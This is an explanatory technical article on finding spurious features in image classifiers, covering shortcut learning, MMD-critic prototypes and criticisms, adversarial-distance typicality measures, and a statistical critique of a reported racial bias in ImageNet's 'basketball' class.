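# Detecting Spurious Features in Image Classifiers with Prototypes and Adversarial Examples

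## Spurious features, shortcuts and biases in image classifiers

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Researchers usually evaluate it by test accuracy, the share of correct labels on pictures not used in training. A classifier can score well while relying on something other than the object the label names. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) describes a standard network that recognised drakes (male ducks) with 95.4% accuracy. Mild random noise over surroundings such as the water cut that accuracy by at least 41.5%, whereas the same noise over parts of the bird, such as the head, cut it by at most 4.6%. Water is a *spurious feature* here, a visual feature that correlates with the class in the data but is not part of what the label means.

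Two kinds of image help people find spurious features. A *prototype* is a real or generated image that represents what the network treats as typical of a class. An *adversarial example* is an input deliberately altered to change the classifier's prediction.

### What a classifier computes

A convolutional network is a neural network that processes images by applying the same small grids of learned weights, called filters, across the whole picture. The first layer records how well each filter matches the pixels at every position. Each later layer does the same to the output of the layer before it, so its responses depend on larger and more complicated patterns. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) made these responses visible and found that features in the higher layers tolerate more variation and separate the classes better. It also tested the network on images with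 parts covered up, and found that the network was highly sensitive to local structure and did not rely only on the general scene. That local structure could still belong to the background, such as rippled water, as well as to the object, such as a bird's beak.

The last step is a weighted sum. For an image x, the layer just before the output holds a list of numbers φ₁(x), φ₂(x) and so on (2,048 of them in ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network). From these the network computes, for each class k,

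fₖ(x) = Σⱼ wₖⱼ φⱼ(x) + bₖ

where the weights wₖⱼ and the constant bₖ come from training. The result is the *logit*, the raw score of the class before the network turns scores into probabilities, and the class with the largest logit is the answer. Every term enters the sum in the same way. If φ₇ responds to feathers and φ₈ to water, a large enough φ₈ can carry "drake" to the top with no help from φ₇.

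Much of the research uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with about 1,300 training images and 50 validation images per class. Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, report that its makers queried image search engines for each class and then had crowd workers confirm that every picture contained the object. The procedure did not account for anything else in the picture. For example, a photograph labeled "airliner" could also be correctly labeled "wing". Stock and Cisse showed crowd workers the validation pictures that the network ResNet-101 had misclassified. When they counted an answer as right if at least four of five workers found it relevant, the error rate fell from 22.69% to 9.47%, so a good part of the measured error reflects the labels. The network also gets no information from a label about which pixels it refers to.

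### Why test accuracy cannot reveal a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), the best-known account of the problem, describes a small network, without convolution, trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When location no longer predicted shape, its performance fell to random guessing, because it had learned to classify the shapes by their location.

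Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules by which pictures they work on. Some rules fail even on the training pictures, such as answering "star" whenever there is a white pixel. Overfitted rules work on the training pictures but fail on new ones from the same source. In the toy example, classifying by location, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or by shape works on both. Only shape, the intended rule, also works on pictures from a systematically different source. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that relies on spurious features and works on the usual test set but fails when those features are absent or misplaced.

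The usual test set cannot tell these rules apart. Researchers normally split one collection at random into training and test pictures, so both follow the same distribution P. The accuracy of a rule h is the probability that h(x) = y for a picture x with label y drawn from P. If location and shape both give the right label for every picture that P produces, both rules have an accuracy of 1. A larger test set only estimates this accuracy more precisely. Only a picture on which the rules disagree, such as a star at the top left, could separate them, and P never produces one.

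Real correlations are seldom perfect, which weakens the argument slightly. Some pictures show otters on dry land, and a network that relies on water will misclassify them. Suppose five of the fifty otter pictures in the validation set are like this and the network fails on all five. Its accuracy on otters is then at most 90%, while its accuracy over all 50,000 validation pictures drops by 0.01 percentage points. Neither figure identifies water as the cause, since failing on five blurred otters would have lowered both figures by the same amount. Singla, Nushi and colleagues make the general point in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* that aggregate scores hide failures concentrated in particular groups of images. Moayeri, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Spuriosity Rankings* that collecting more photographs of the same kind does not help, because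 the spurious features stay just as correlated with the labels.

A network can rely on the water even when the otter is also in the picture. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives several reasons for this. Training rewards correct labels regardless of how the network arrives at them. It also tends to favour the easiest rule to learn, and a spurious feature can be a less noisy predictor of the label than the object itself in the available data. The network's design matters too. Geirhos and colleagues note that convolution would have ruled out the location shortcut in the toy example. Convolutional networks have other weaknesses, including a reliance on texture. Standard networks classify a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant as "elephant".

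### Core features, spurious features and bias

A *core feature* is part of what the class label means. Singla and Feizi distinguish core features, which always belong to the definition of the object, from spurious features, which are only likely to appear beside it, such as fingers in pictures of a band aid or food on a plate. The same feature can therefore be core for one class and spurious for another. Water, for example, is spurious for "otter" but not for "lakeshore". Moayeri and colleagues found a unit in a network that responds to flowers, which are core for "daisy" and spurious for "monarch butterfly".

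Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it is not causal, because it arose by chance or because a third variable drives both sides. Machine learning research rarely uses this definition. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 papers and found only 12 that used a causal criterion. The criteria in the rest were whether the correlation holds on unseen data (126 papers), whether it is relevant to the task (104), whether it does social or ethical harm (80), and whether a person would use it (53). A paper could count more than once.

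Calling a feature core or spurious is a judgement of relevance. People can make this judgement for a single class without knowing what data the classifier will later be used on, but it depends on the list of labels. Bell and Wang discuss an ImageNet photograph of an angler posing with a catch, labelled "tench" after the fish. The angler is irrelevant only because ImageNet has no class for anglers.

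The strength of a feature's correlation with the label is a poor guide to whether the feature is spurious. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) defines a spurious attribute as one that is non-predictive of the label, but *Navigating Shortcuts* rightly objects that even a perfect correlation can be spurious. Suppose a photographer's signature appears on every picture of a waterbird in a dataset and on no picture of a landbird. The signature predicts the label perfectly, yet it is a very bad feature for a network to learn. Its correlation with the label comes from how the pictures were collected, so a better sample would remove it. The correlation between waterbirds and water backgrounds would remain even in a representative sample, because waterbirds really do spend their time near water.

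*Bias* is the least precise of these terms. Stock and Cisse call a learned pattern an undesirable bias when it strongly influences the model's decisions and conflicts with the values of the society in which the model operates. Moayeri and colleagues use the word for the gap in accuracy between images with and without the spurious features. A network that recognises cows by the grass is biased in the second sense but not the first, because relying on grass doesn't conflict with society's values.

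Some failures look like shortcuts but involve no spurious feature. Singla, Nushi and colleagues found that a network's error rate on purses rose by 10.94 percentage points when a feature that responds to the buckle was weak. They regard the buckle as causally related to the class and call it overemphasised. But many purses have no buckle, so it is not a core feature under Singla and Feizi's strict definition either. Singla, Nushi and colleagues leave it to human experts to decide which kind of failure has occurred.

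### Correlation, reliance and harm

A statement such as "the network has a spurious feature for hummingbirds" can mean that the feature is correlated with the class in the data, that the network relies on it, or that this reliance is harmful. Each claim needs its own evidence. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) use the example of a bird feeder to distinguish these claims in *Spurious Features Everywhere*.

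Correlation can be checked by looking at the data. A feeder is visible in 15% of the ImageNet training pictures of hummingbirds, but feeders also exist without hummingbirds, so a feeder does not imply a hummingbird. The data alone don't show whether the network uses feeders, since it might ignore them altogether.

*Reliance* is the degree to which changing a feature changes the network's output. Measuring it requires an intervention, such as removing or adding the feeder and checking how the logit changes. Neuhaus and colleagues use "spurious" only for features that the classifier has picked up, whereas Singla and Feizi's definition applies to the data alone. Readers moving between the two papers can easily mistake a statement about photographs for a statement about a network.

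A network may use a feeder as a hint for "hummingbird" but still require a bird in the image. Neuhaus and colleagues call a spurious feature *harmful* only when it triggers the class by itself, with no object of that class present. Feeders meet this definition because several ImageNet networks classify photographs of a feeder alone, and even of bees on a feeder, as "hummingbird". The definition covers only false positives. It excludes missed objects, such as an otter that the network fails to recognize because there is no water. Finding those errors requires a different experiment, using images that contain the object without the feature. Neither experiment measures harm to people.

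### Three hard cases

Water behind an otter is spurious by definition, since an otter on a rock is still an otter, but it is useful for classification. In a similar example from Bell and Wang, the moon drives both the tidal range and the brightness of the night, so their correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, yet one still predicts the other fairly well. People also use context. Geirhos and colleagues cite experiments in which people react faster to an object in its expected surroundings, though missing context affects them much less than it affects networks. It would therefore be odd to require a classifier to ignore water. The harm from relying on water depends on how much accuracy the classifier loses on otters ashore, how often it reports otters in empty ponds, and which images it will meet in use.

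Whether a jersey is a spurious feature for "basketball" depends on what the label means. Stock and Cisse took a picture that a network had correctly classified as "basketball" and uncovered its regions in order of their importance to the classification. The player's jersey and skin appeared before the ball. The jersey is spurious if "basketball" means the ball, but arguably core if it means the game. Skin colour is not core under either meaning. However, the evidence is limited to one picture, and because a single region can contain both cloth and skin, the ordering does not show which of them affected the classification.

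Some features that predict the class are nearly invisible to people. Geirhos and colleagues report work that found such features in high-frequency pixel patterns, and they interpret adversarial examples as, at least in part, changes to these patterns. The patterns remain predictive on the usual test set, but they are spurious under a definition based on the meaning of the label, because a texture that people cannot see is not part of what they mean by "otter". Calling such patterns spurious is harder to justify in medicine, where the aim may be to outperform the doctor. They are also hard to detect with prototypes, because a person looking at a prototype cannot pick them out. A network's reliance on them can still be measured. *Navigating Shortcuts* describes a method by Wang and colleagues that removes one frequency band after another from the images and ranks the bands by their effect on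 the network's error.

### Four steps of detection

The work of finding a spurious feature divides into four steps.

1. Propose a feature. A person or a procedure singles out a candidate, either in the images or among the units inside the network. Singla and Feizi warn that people who draw up the list from imagination miss whatever they did not think of.
2. Describe it. Singla, Nushi and colleagues show a set of images that all strongly activate one unit and that all contain sky, water and ground. Only heatmaps, which mark the responsible pixels, showed that the unit responds to the ground.
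3. Test reliance. The tester changes the feature, leaves the rest of the image alone and measures the effect on the output. The choice of change matters. Singla and Feizi decided against blacking regions out, because networks have not trained on pictures with black holes in them and might fail for that reason alone. They added noise instead.
4. Judge whether it is spurious. This means comparing the description with the meaning of the label, and no measurement on the network can replace it.

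Prototypes are mainly used to propose and describe features. Adversarial examples give more direct evidence of whether a classifier relies on a feature, since they show whether changing the input changes the classifier's answer. The order of the steps can vary. Singla and Feizi had crowd workers judge the features first and tested reliance afterwards. A wrong description undermines the result at any stage, because a sound test of reliance on "water" means little if the unit responds to the shoreline.

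Some methods do not need a human judge. According to *Navigating Shortcuts*, they rely instead on assumptions, for instance that shortcuts are easier to learn than the relevant features, or that the data include a few pictures without the spurious feature. The second assumption fails if, for example, every waterbird picture has the photographer's signature on it.

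## Choosing prototypes and criticisms from a dataset

ImageNet has too many training photographs of otters for a person to study closely, so someone looking for spurious features needs a rule for choosing a few. A rule that only compares the photographs with one another produces a summary of the data, but one that also uses the network's outputs can reflect what the network has learned from the data.

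### MMD-critic

*Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) introduced MMD-critic, which selects prototypes and then *criticisms*, real images of the class that the prototypes represent badly. Kim and colleagues argue that people tend to over-generalise from typical examples, and that a few exceptions guard against this. For example, someone who has seen only swimming otters may conclude that every photograph in the class shows water, and seeing one otter on a rock corrects that impression.

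The method compares images by means of a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two images. A common choice is

k(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²)

which equals 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows, at a rate set by the constant γ. The distance can be between raw pixels or between lists of numbers that a network computes from the images. According to Jitkrittum (2017), in journal-club slides of the same title as the paper, Kim and colleagues used pixels for handwritten digits and lists of 2,048 numbers from a trained network for ImageNet.

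Let the class contain n images, x₁ to xₙ, and let S be a set of m prototypes from among them. MMD-critic looks for the set S that maximises

J(S) = (2/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ∈S k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (1/m²) Σᵢ∈S Σⱼ∈S k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The first term is twice the average similarity between the prototypes and the whole class. The second is the average similarity among the prototypes, and subtracting it discourages near-duplicates. J is a constant minus the squared maximum mean discrepancy (the "MMD" of the name, a measure of how much two distributions differ), so a higher J means the prototypes match the class better.

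Checking every possible set would take too long. MMD-critic therefore starts with no prototypes, calculates J for each image it could add, adds the one that gives the highest value, and repeats until it has m.

A small example shows how this works. Suppose a class has five photographs of otters, A to E. A, B, C and D show otters in water, and any two of them have a similarity of 0.9. E shows an otter on a rock and has a similarity of 0.1 to each of the others. Every image has a similarity of 1 to itself. The similarities of A to all five images add up to 1 + 3 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 3.8, and those of E to 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4. As a single prototype, A scores (2/5) × 3.8 − 1 = 0.52, and E scores (2/5) × 1.4 − 1 = −0.44. B, C and D tie with A, so the method can start with any of these four. If it starts with A, the second prototype is either another swimming otter or E:

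J(A, B) = (2/10) × 7.6 − (1/4) × 3.8 = 0.57

J(A, E) = (2/10) × 5.2 − (1/4) × 2.2 = 0.49

B wins, and with m = 2 both prototypes show otters in water.

To find criticisms, MMD-critic calculates the *witness function* for each remaining image:

f(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ) − (1/m) Σⱼ∈S k(x, xⱼ)

The witness for an image x is its average similarity to the class minus its average similarity to the prototypes. A positive value means that the prototypes under-represent images like x, and a negative value means that they over-represent them. MMD-critic selects images whose witness is far from zero in either direction. For E the witness is 1.4/5 − 0.1 = 0.18. For C and D it is 3.8/5 − 0.9 = −0.14. E becomes the criticism because its witness is slightly farther from zero.

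If the user asks for several criticisms, a further term discourages choosing similar ones. This term is the logarithm of the determinant of the criticisms' similarity matrix. For two criticisms with similarity s, it equals ln(1 − s²), which is −0.01 when s is 0.1 and −1.66 when s is 0.9, so it penalizes near-duplicates heavily.

### What MMD-critic's choices mean

Whether an image counts as a prototype or a criticism can depend on m, the number of prototypes the user asks for. In the example, the otter on the rock (E) is a criticism when m is 2 but becomes the third prototype when m is 3, because J(A, B, E) is 0.62 and J(A, B, C) is only 0.59. Kim and colleagues leave the choice of kernel and of the numbers of prototypes and criticisms to future work.

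The size of the class matters too. In a class of 1,300 photographs, a single otter on a rock with a similarity of 0.1 to all the others would have a witness of (1 − 0.1)/1,300, or about 0.0007. Ordinary variation among the swimming otters could easily exceed that. A hundred such otters with a similarity of 0.9 to one another would each have a witness of about 0.06. So the method is better at finding groups that the prototypes miss than single oddities. This suits the search for spurious features, because the images that lack a common background usually form a group. On ImageNet dog breeds, the criticisms included dogs in motion, a black-and-white picture and dogs in costumes, which Kim and colleagues describe as unusual but potentially frequent.

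As Jitkrittum explains, the greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible J if adding an image never lowers J and never raises it more for a larger set than for a smaller set inside it. The otters violate both conditions. E alone scores −0.44, less than the 0 of an empty set. Adding E lowers J by 0.03 when A is the only prototype, but raises it by 0.05 when A and B are both in the set. The proof for MMD-critic also requires the similarity between different images to be very low, at most 1/(n³ + 2n² − 2n − 3). That is 1/162 for five images and about one in 2.2 billion for 1,300. With such a kernel, hardly any two photographs would count as similar. The search can still work well without the guarantee, and here it finds the best pair and the best set of three.

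The witness function comes from statistics. According to *Model Criticism in Latent Space* (2017), Lloyd and Ghahramani used it to find where a statistical model was wrong by comparing observed data with data the model generated. It estimates the difference poorly when the data has many dimensions, so they advised reducing the number of dimensions first. MMD-critic replaces the statistical model with the prototypes. Its criticisms therefore show where the prototypes fail to represent the class, and a classifier might still handle those images well.

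To test the prototypes, Kim and colleagues classified handwritten digits by giving each new digit the label of its nearest prototype. The error rate was similar to or lower than that of earlier selection methods, and the advantage was clearest with few prototypes. *MARGIN* (2017) presents another method, which infers prototypes and criticisms together. Its prototypes did about as well as MMD-critic's. Its criticisms led to significantly higher test errors, which is desirable because criticisms are supposed to represent the class badly.

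Unlike the previous two tests, a pilot study by Kim and colleagues involved people trying to understand the images. Jitkrittum reproduces its details. Four participants saw a photograph of an animal and used example images to assign it to one of six groups, such as red fox or kit fox. They were right 87.5% of the time with prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes only, 55% with the same number of random images, and 56% with a hundred or more images per group. They answered fastest with prototypes alone, taking 1.04 minutes per question, compared to 1.37 when they also had criticisms.

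Each participant answered only 18 questions that counted, and the standard deviations range from 20 to 41 percentage points. In their slides, Kim and colleagues give the number of participants as three. The machine learning conference NIPS (2016) published the reviews with the paper. One reviewer pointed out that participants might have done just as well with randomly chosen criticisms. Another objected that choosing criticisms looks much like detecting outliers, but the paper doesn't compare MMD-critic with any outlier-detection method.

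### Selecting images by attacking the classifier

For Stock and Cisse, MMD-critic's main weakness is that it uses the classifier only indirectly. It can compare images by the values φⱼ(x) in the layer before the output, but all of these values then count equally towards the distance, whatever their weights in the logits. A feature with zero weight for "otter" can therefore make two otter photographs count as dissimilar, even though it has no effect on the otter logit.

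Their alternative ranks images by *adversarial distance*, which is how large a change, or how many attack steps, it takes to alter the classifier's answer. The attack uses the loss ℓ, the number that training tries to reduce. The loss is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. An attacker wants to raise it as much as possible without changing any pixel value by more than a small amount ε. Finding the best such change exactly is difficult, so the attacker treats the loss as a linear function near the image x:

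ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + Σᵢ gᵢ δᵢ

Here δᵢ is the change to pixel value i, and gᵢ is the gradient, the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. Each term of the sum is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and is as big as the limit allows. The attacked image is therefore

x̃ = x + ε · sign(g)

This is the *fast gradient sign method*, which Stock and Cisse credit to Goodfellow and colleagues. If an image had three pixel values with gradients of 2, −0.5 and 0.1, the method would change them by +ε, −ε and +ε, and the loss would rise by about 2.6ε. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so imperceptible changes to each one can have a large combined effect on the loss.

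The linear approximation becomes less accurate as the image moves further from x. The iterated version of the method therefore takes several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each. Stock and Cisse used steps of 0.001 and allowed at most ten, so no pixel value changed by more than 0.01. If the values run from 0 to 1, that is less than three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. The attack still cut a ResNet-101's accuracy from 77.31% to 7.96%.

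For each class, Stock and Cisse choose as prototypes the images that the network still classifies correctly after ten steps, and as criticisms the images whose classification changes after one step. Few images qualify as prototypes. If 7.96% do, an average class has about four among its fifty validation images. The rule also doesn't rank prototypes by how typical they are.

If an image resists the attack for ten steps, the evidence for its class is strong, but that evidence can come from any feature the network uses. Suppose a network relies on water to recognise otters. Otters in open water should then resist the attack for longer than otters on land, so water should be more common among the prototypes than in the class as a whole. MMD-critic's prototypes would also show water, but mainly because most of the photographs do, so adversarial prototypes are better evidence about the network.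 Stock and Cisse compared prototypes with the whole class in this way to argue that a network had a racial bias in its "basketball" class. However, water might be more common among the prototypes for another reason, for instance if otters in water are also larger or sharper in the pictures, so a test of reliance is still necessary.

Criticisms are also ambiguous. An image can change class after one step either because it lacks a feature that the network relies on or because a second label fits it nearly as well. In Stock and Cisse's data, an attack changed the network's label for a photograph of a jeep to "ambulance", and the part of the picture that supported the new label included a red cross. Crowd workers whom they showed attacked images agreed with the network's new label for 22.01% of them. Such images reflect ImageNet's policy of one label per picture more than any shortcut.

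### Do the selected images help people?

Stock and Cisse tested their rule with a task much like the one in the pilot study. Crowd workers saw six example images from each of six classes and assigned a further image to one of the classes. Random guessing would be right 16.7% of the time. In one of the seven conditions, the examples were random images of each class. The other six conditions chose examples by adversarial distance, MMD-critic or the network's confidence (for example, above 0.9 for prototypes and below 0.1 for criticisms), and showed either six prototypes or three prototypes and three criticisms per class. Stock and Cisse kept only answers that took between 20 seconds and 3 minutes, which left 1,600 answers.

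| Selection rule | Six prototypes | Three prototypes, three criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial distance | 55.02% | 57.06% |
| MMD-critic | 53.18% | 50.64% |
| Network's confidence | 52.44% | 49.36% |

With random images, workers were right 49.80% of the time.

Adding criticisms to the prototypes raised the score by 2.04 points with adversarial selection, but lowered it by 2.54 points with MMD-critic and by 3.08 points with confidence. These figures contradict Stock and Cisse's conclusion that adding criticisms always helps people grasp the class. The MMD-critic result also conflicts with the pilot study, in which criticisms added 12.5 points. *SAMOSA* (2025), on choosing which images people should label, still cites the pilot as evidence that criticisms help. The number of examples was fixed at six, so each criticism replaced a prototype, and workers may lose more from the missing prototype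 than they gain from the criticism.

The other conclusion, that adversarial selection represents the classes better than MMD-critic does, has only weak support. The table in the paper gives a "Std" of between 3.22 and 3.26 for each condition without explaining the term. These values are close to the standard error expected from 1,600/7, or about 229, answers per condition, which is roughly 3.3 points. They are too small to be the standard deviation of individual answers, which would be about 50 points if half the answers were right. If these are standard errors, the gap of 6.42 points between the two methods with criticisms has a standard error of √(3.22² + 3.25²) = 4.57 points, so the gap is about 1.4 standard errors. Stock and Cisse do not make this calculation. A difference of that size arises by chance fairly often, especially between the best of seven conditions and another picked for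 comparison. The gap between adversarial selection and random images is about 1.6 standard errors. With prototypes only, adversarial selection leads MMD-critic by less than half a standard error.

Even clearly better results would not show that adversarial prototypes reveal shortcuts. The workers had to match a photograph with its class, which they could do by looking at the object. Prototypes that all show otters in water might represent the class poorly but still show clearly what the network relies on. To test whether prototypes reveal shortcuts, people would have to use them to predict the network's answers, including its mistakes.

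### Five measures of typicality

Counting attack steps gives a rough measure of how far an image is from being classified differently. Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, instead used the size of the smallest change that an attack can find, normally measured by its Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes). This method is generally more accurate but takes 10 to 100 times as long. It is still an estimate, because a better attack might find a smaller change.

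Carlini and colleagues compared this measure with four others. They gave no general definition of a well-represented image because they wanted to see how much different definitions agree.

- Adversarial distance ranks an image as well represented if it takes a large change to alter its classification.
- Holdout retraining first trains a network on data that include the image, and then continues the training on other data. If the network's output for the image barely changes, the image is well represented.
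- Ensemble agreement uses many networks of different sizes, trained on different parts of the data, and measures how similar their outputs for the image are.
- Model confidence is the average, over such a group of networks, of the highest probability that each network gives to any class.
- Private training limits how much any single image can affect the network, by shrinking its contribution and adding noise. An image is well represented if the networks classify it reliably even under a strict limit.

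Carlini and colleagues applied these measures to ImageNet and to three simpler datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). The measures correlated strongly overall. The correlation was highest between agreement and confidence, as expected, since both use the same kind of ensemble. On the three simpler datasets, adversarial distance correlated very strongly with holdout retraining. This may be because adversarial distance involves moving the image towards the boundary between two classes, while holdout retraining involves moving the boundary. On ImageNet, adversarial distance correlated most strongly with agreement and confidence.

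They also checked the rankings against human judgement on every dataset except ImageNet. In total, 400 people assessed over 100,000 images. Each person repeatedly saw nine random images of one class and picked either the best or the worst example. Their choices correlated with all five measures. For instance, 25% of the MNIST digits picked as worst were in the lowest tenth by adversarial distance. But when 50 people saw the same sets of nine, agreement was 80% on the worst image and only 27% on the best, where random choice would give 11%. The study is therefore better evidence that the measures find bad examples than that they find good prototypes.

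Matching human judgement also matters less for finding shortcuts than it may seem. People and a network that relies on water might both choose a swimming otter as the best example. Images that people consider typical but the network classifies by only a small margin, such as a clear photograph of an otter on a lawn, would be more informative. Carlini and colleagues instead looked at images on which their measures disagree.

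### When the measures disagree

Handwritten ones in MNIST have very high average confidence but a low adversarial distance, meaning that a small change is enough to make a network classify them as another digit. Both can be true because confidence depends on how far the top logit is ahead of the others, while adversarial distance also depends on how quickly that lead can shrink as the pixels change. Suppose an image has a lead of 6, and the lead falls by up to 12 for each unit of change in the pixels. If the logits are roughly linear, a change of size 0.5 is enough to alter the answer. An image with a lead of only 3 that falls by at most 2 per unit needs a change of size 1.5. The first image is therefore more typical when measured by confidence, but less typical when measured by adversarial distance.

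Carlini and colleagues used such disagreements to pick out two groups of images. The first group, *memorised exceptions*, scores in the top quarter on the ensemble measures but in the bottom half on private training and on the measures of distance to the boundary. The networks classify these images confidently, but apparently only because they have memorised them. In Fashion-MNIST, the group includes "shirts" that look like dresses, shorts and T-shirts. Some memorised exceptions probably just have questionable labels, since the group includes images from ImageNet classes that are hard to tell apart even by name, such as "laptop" and "notebook", or "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

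*Uncommon submodes* are rare but coherent variants of a class. They score in the bottom quarter on private training and in the top half on the other measures. Private training limits what the network can learn from only a few images. In MNIST, this group contains every "1" with serifs in the training set.

Both groups matter for spurious features. If a few training photographs show otters on land, a network that normally relies on water may memorise them. Selecting by confidence could then make one of these photographs a prototype, and a viewer would wrongly conclude that the network recognises otters well without water. Adversarial distance might correctly rank the same photograph as an exception. If otters on land are common enough for the network to learn them as a variant, they may instead appear as an uncommon submode. Carlini and colleagues did not test either case, and their method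 cannot distinguish images with unusual objects from images with unusual backgrounds.

Their training experiments do show that the rankings are relevant to learning. Networks trained only on well-represented images reached very high accuracy on well-represented test images and lost accuracy almost entirely on the outliers. But outliers can be useful for training too. On MNIST, training on only the 5,000 least typical digits gave nearly 99% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, images in the middle of the ranking worked better than those at the bottom, many of which are ambiguous or mislabeled.

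### How far typicality depends on the attack and the network

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Feature Learning with Emergent Data-Driven Prototypicality*, object that adversarial selection depends heavily on the attack and on how one measures the size of a change. Two images with four pixel values each illustrate the second point, if we again treat the logits as linear. The first image has a lead of 1, which depends on a single pixel value and falls by 1 for each unit of change in it. The second has a lead of 1.5, which depends on all four values and falls by 0.5 per unit of change in each. In Euclidean length, the smallest change that alters the answer is 1 for the first image and 1.5 for the second, so the second is more typical. If size means the largest change to any single value, as in the fast gradient sign method, the results are 1 and 0.75, so the first is more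 typical.

The evidence conflicts on how often this happens with real images. Guo and colleagues state that measures like those of Carlini and colleagues usually depend heavily on how the network is trained. Carlini and colleagues found instead that their five measures gave much the same results after large changes in the training settings and even in the network's design. They had rejected two other candidate measures, including one based on the size of the gradient, because those did vary. A user can reduce the risk by repeating the selection with a second attack and keeping the images that rank highly under both attacks.

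Newer measures of typicality often avoid attacks. *Estimating Example Difficulty Using Variance of Gradients* (2022) scores images by how much their gradients vary. Low-scoring images have less cluttered backgrounds and show the object from more typical angles than high-scoring images, which also include memorised examples. A person who looks only at low-scoring images may therefore see few of the objects that often appear with the class, such as a bird feeder next to a hummingbird. A plain background such as water could still stand out.

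Guo and colleagues go further and use no class labels. Their method maps each image to a point in a curved space so that typical images tend to end up near the centre. They regard typicality as a property of the dataset, which should stay the same whatever features a network has learned. That is reasonable for summarising a collection of photographs, but it removes information needed to find shortcuts, because two networks can learn different rules from the same photographs and only a measure that depends on the network can show the difference. The same concern applies to Carlini and colleagues' result. The more stable a ranking is across networks, the more it reflects the data and any shortcuts the networks share, and the less it can reveal about a shortcut that only one of them has learned.

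## From prototypes to a claim of bias: the basketball class

Stock and Cisse used adversarial distance to look for biases in a network trained on ImageNet. They examined the class "basketball", whose photographs often show people, and concluded that the network treats pictures of black people as typical of the class. If that is right, the method can find spurious features that nobody thought to look for. But the evidence is weaker than their conclusion suggests, and it does not isolate skin colour as the cause.

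### The evidence

Prototypes are images that withstand ten attack steps, and criticisms are images that change class after one. Stock and Cisse counted how many of each show at least one black person and how many show at least one white person, and compared the results with the training photographs.

| "Basketball" photographs | At least one black person | At least one white person |
|---|---|---|
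| Training photographs | 53% | 55% |
| Prototypes | 78% | 44% |
| Criticisms | 20% | 90% |

The rows add up to more than 100% because some photographs show both black and white people. The two groups appear about equally often in the training photographs, but black people are more common among the prototypes and white people among the criticisms.

Stock and Cisse then collected pairs of similar pictures from the internet whose main visible difference was the skin colour of the people. A ResNet-101 classified every picture with a black person as "basketball" and gave the matching pictures other labels.

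They also used a method called LIME to rank the regions of the correctly classified basketball picture mentioned earlier. It divides a picture into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and makes copies of the picture with random patches hidden (1,000 copies in this study). It then runs the network on every copy and fits a simple approximation to the results:

h(z) = Σⱼ wⱼ zⱼ

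Here zⱼ is 1 if patch j is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and copies that resemble the original count for more in the fit. A patch with a large positive weight wⱼ supports the label. Stock and Cisse write in their text that the jersey and skin colour come first. Their caption for the same picture doesn't mention skin, and says that the first feature to appear includes the writing on the jersey and that the ball comes next.

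They give two further examples, without counts. The network very often classified pictures of Asian people dressed in red as "ping-pong ball", and it often classified pictures of a blue sky with street lamps as "traffic light". The first example combines ethnicity with clothing colour, and separating their effects would also require pictures of Asian people in other colours and of other people in red.

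Stock and Cisse call the reasons for the basketball result unclear, but hypothesize that black people appear more often in "basketball" than in ImageNet's other classes, even though the class itself is balanced. A classifier has to tell classes apart, so a feature's usefulness depends on how much more common it is in one class than in the others. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of the photographs in the other classes show a black person and 25% show a white person. Seeing a black person would then multiply the odds of "basketball" by 0.53/0.05 = 10.6, while seeing a white person would multiply them by only 0.55/0.25 = 2.2. If the hypothesis is right, balancing the photographs within the class would not remove the bias. Testing the hypothesis would require counting people in the other 999 classes, which Stock and Cisse did not do.

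### Four premises

To get from this evidence to the claim that the network relies on skin colour, one has to accept four premises:

1. Photographs that resist the attack are the ones the network finds typical.
2. Black people are more common among the prototypes than in the class as a whole.
3. The network therefore associates black people with "basketball".
4. Skin colour itself, and not something that goes with it, causes this association.

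The first premise can fail because a photograph may change class quickly when a second label fits it nearly as well, as with the jeep and the ambulance. If white people appear more often in photographs that could also be labelled "volleyball", they will be more common among the criticisms even if the people in the photographs have no effect on the network's prediction.

The difference between the prototypes and the class is hard to assess because Stock and Cisse inspected only "a reduced subset" of the prototypes and criticisms, and they do not give its size or explain how they chose it. The smallest groups that fit their percentages are nine prototypes, seven of them with a black person, and ten criticisms, two of them with a black person. If each of nine photographs had a 53% chance of showing a black person, seven or more would do so about 12% of the time. The difference between prototypes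 and criticisms is stronger evidence. If these nineteen photographs were divided at random into groups of nine and ten, the group of nine would include at least seven with a black person only about 2% of the time. Larger groups with the same percentages would be even less likely to arise by chance. Stock and Cisse may also have compared two different collections, because the 53% refers to training photographs, while the examples they display are test photographs, of which the class has only fifty.

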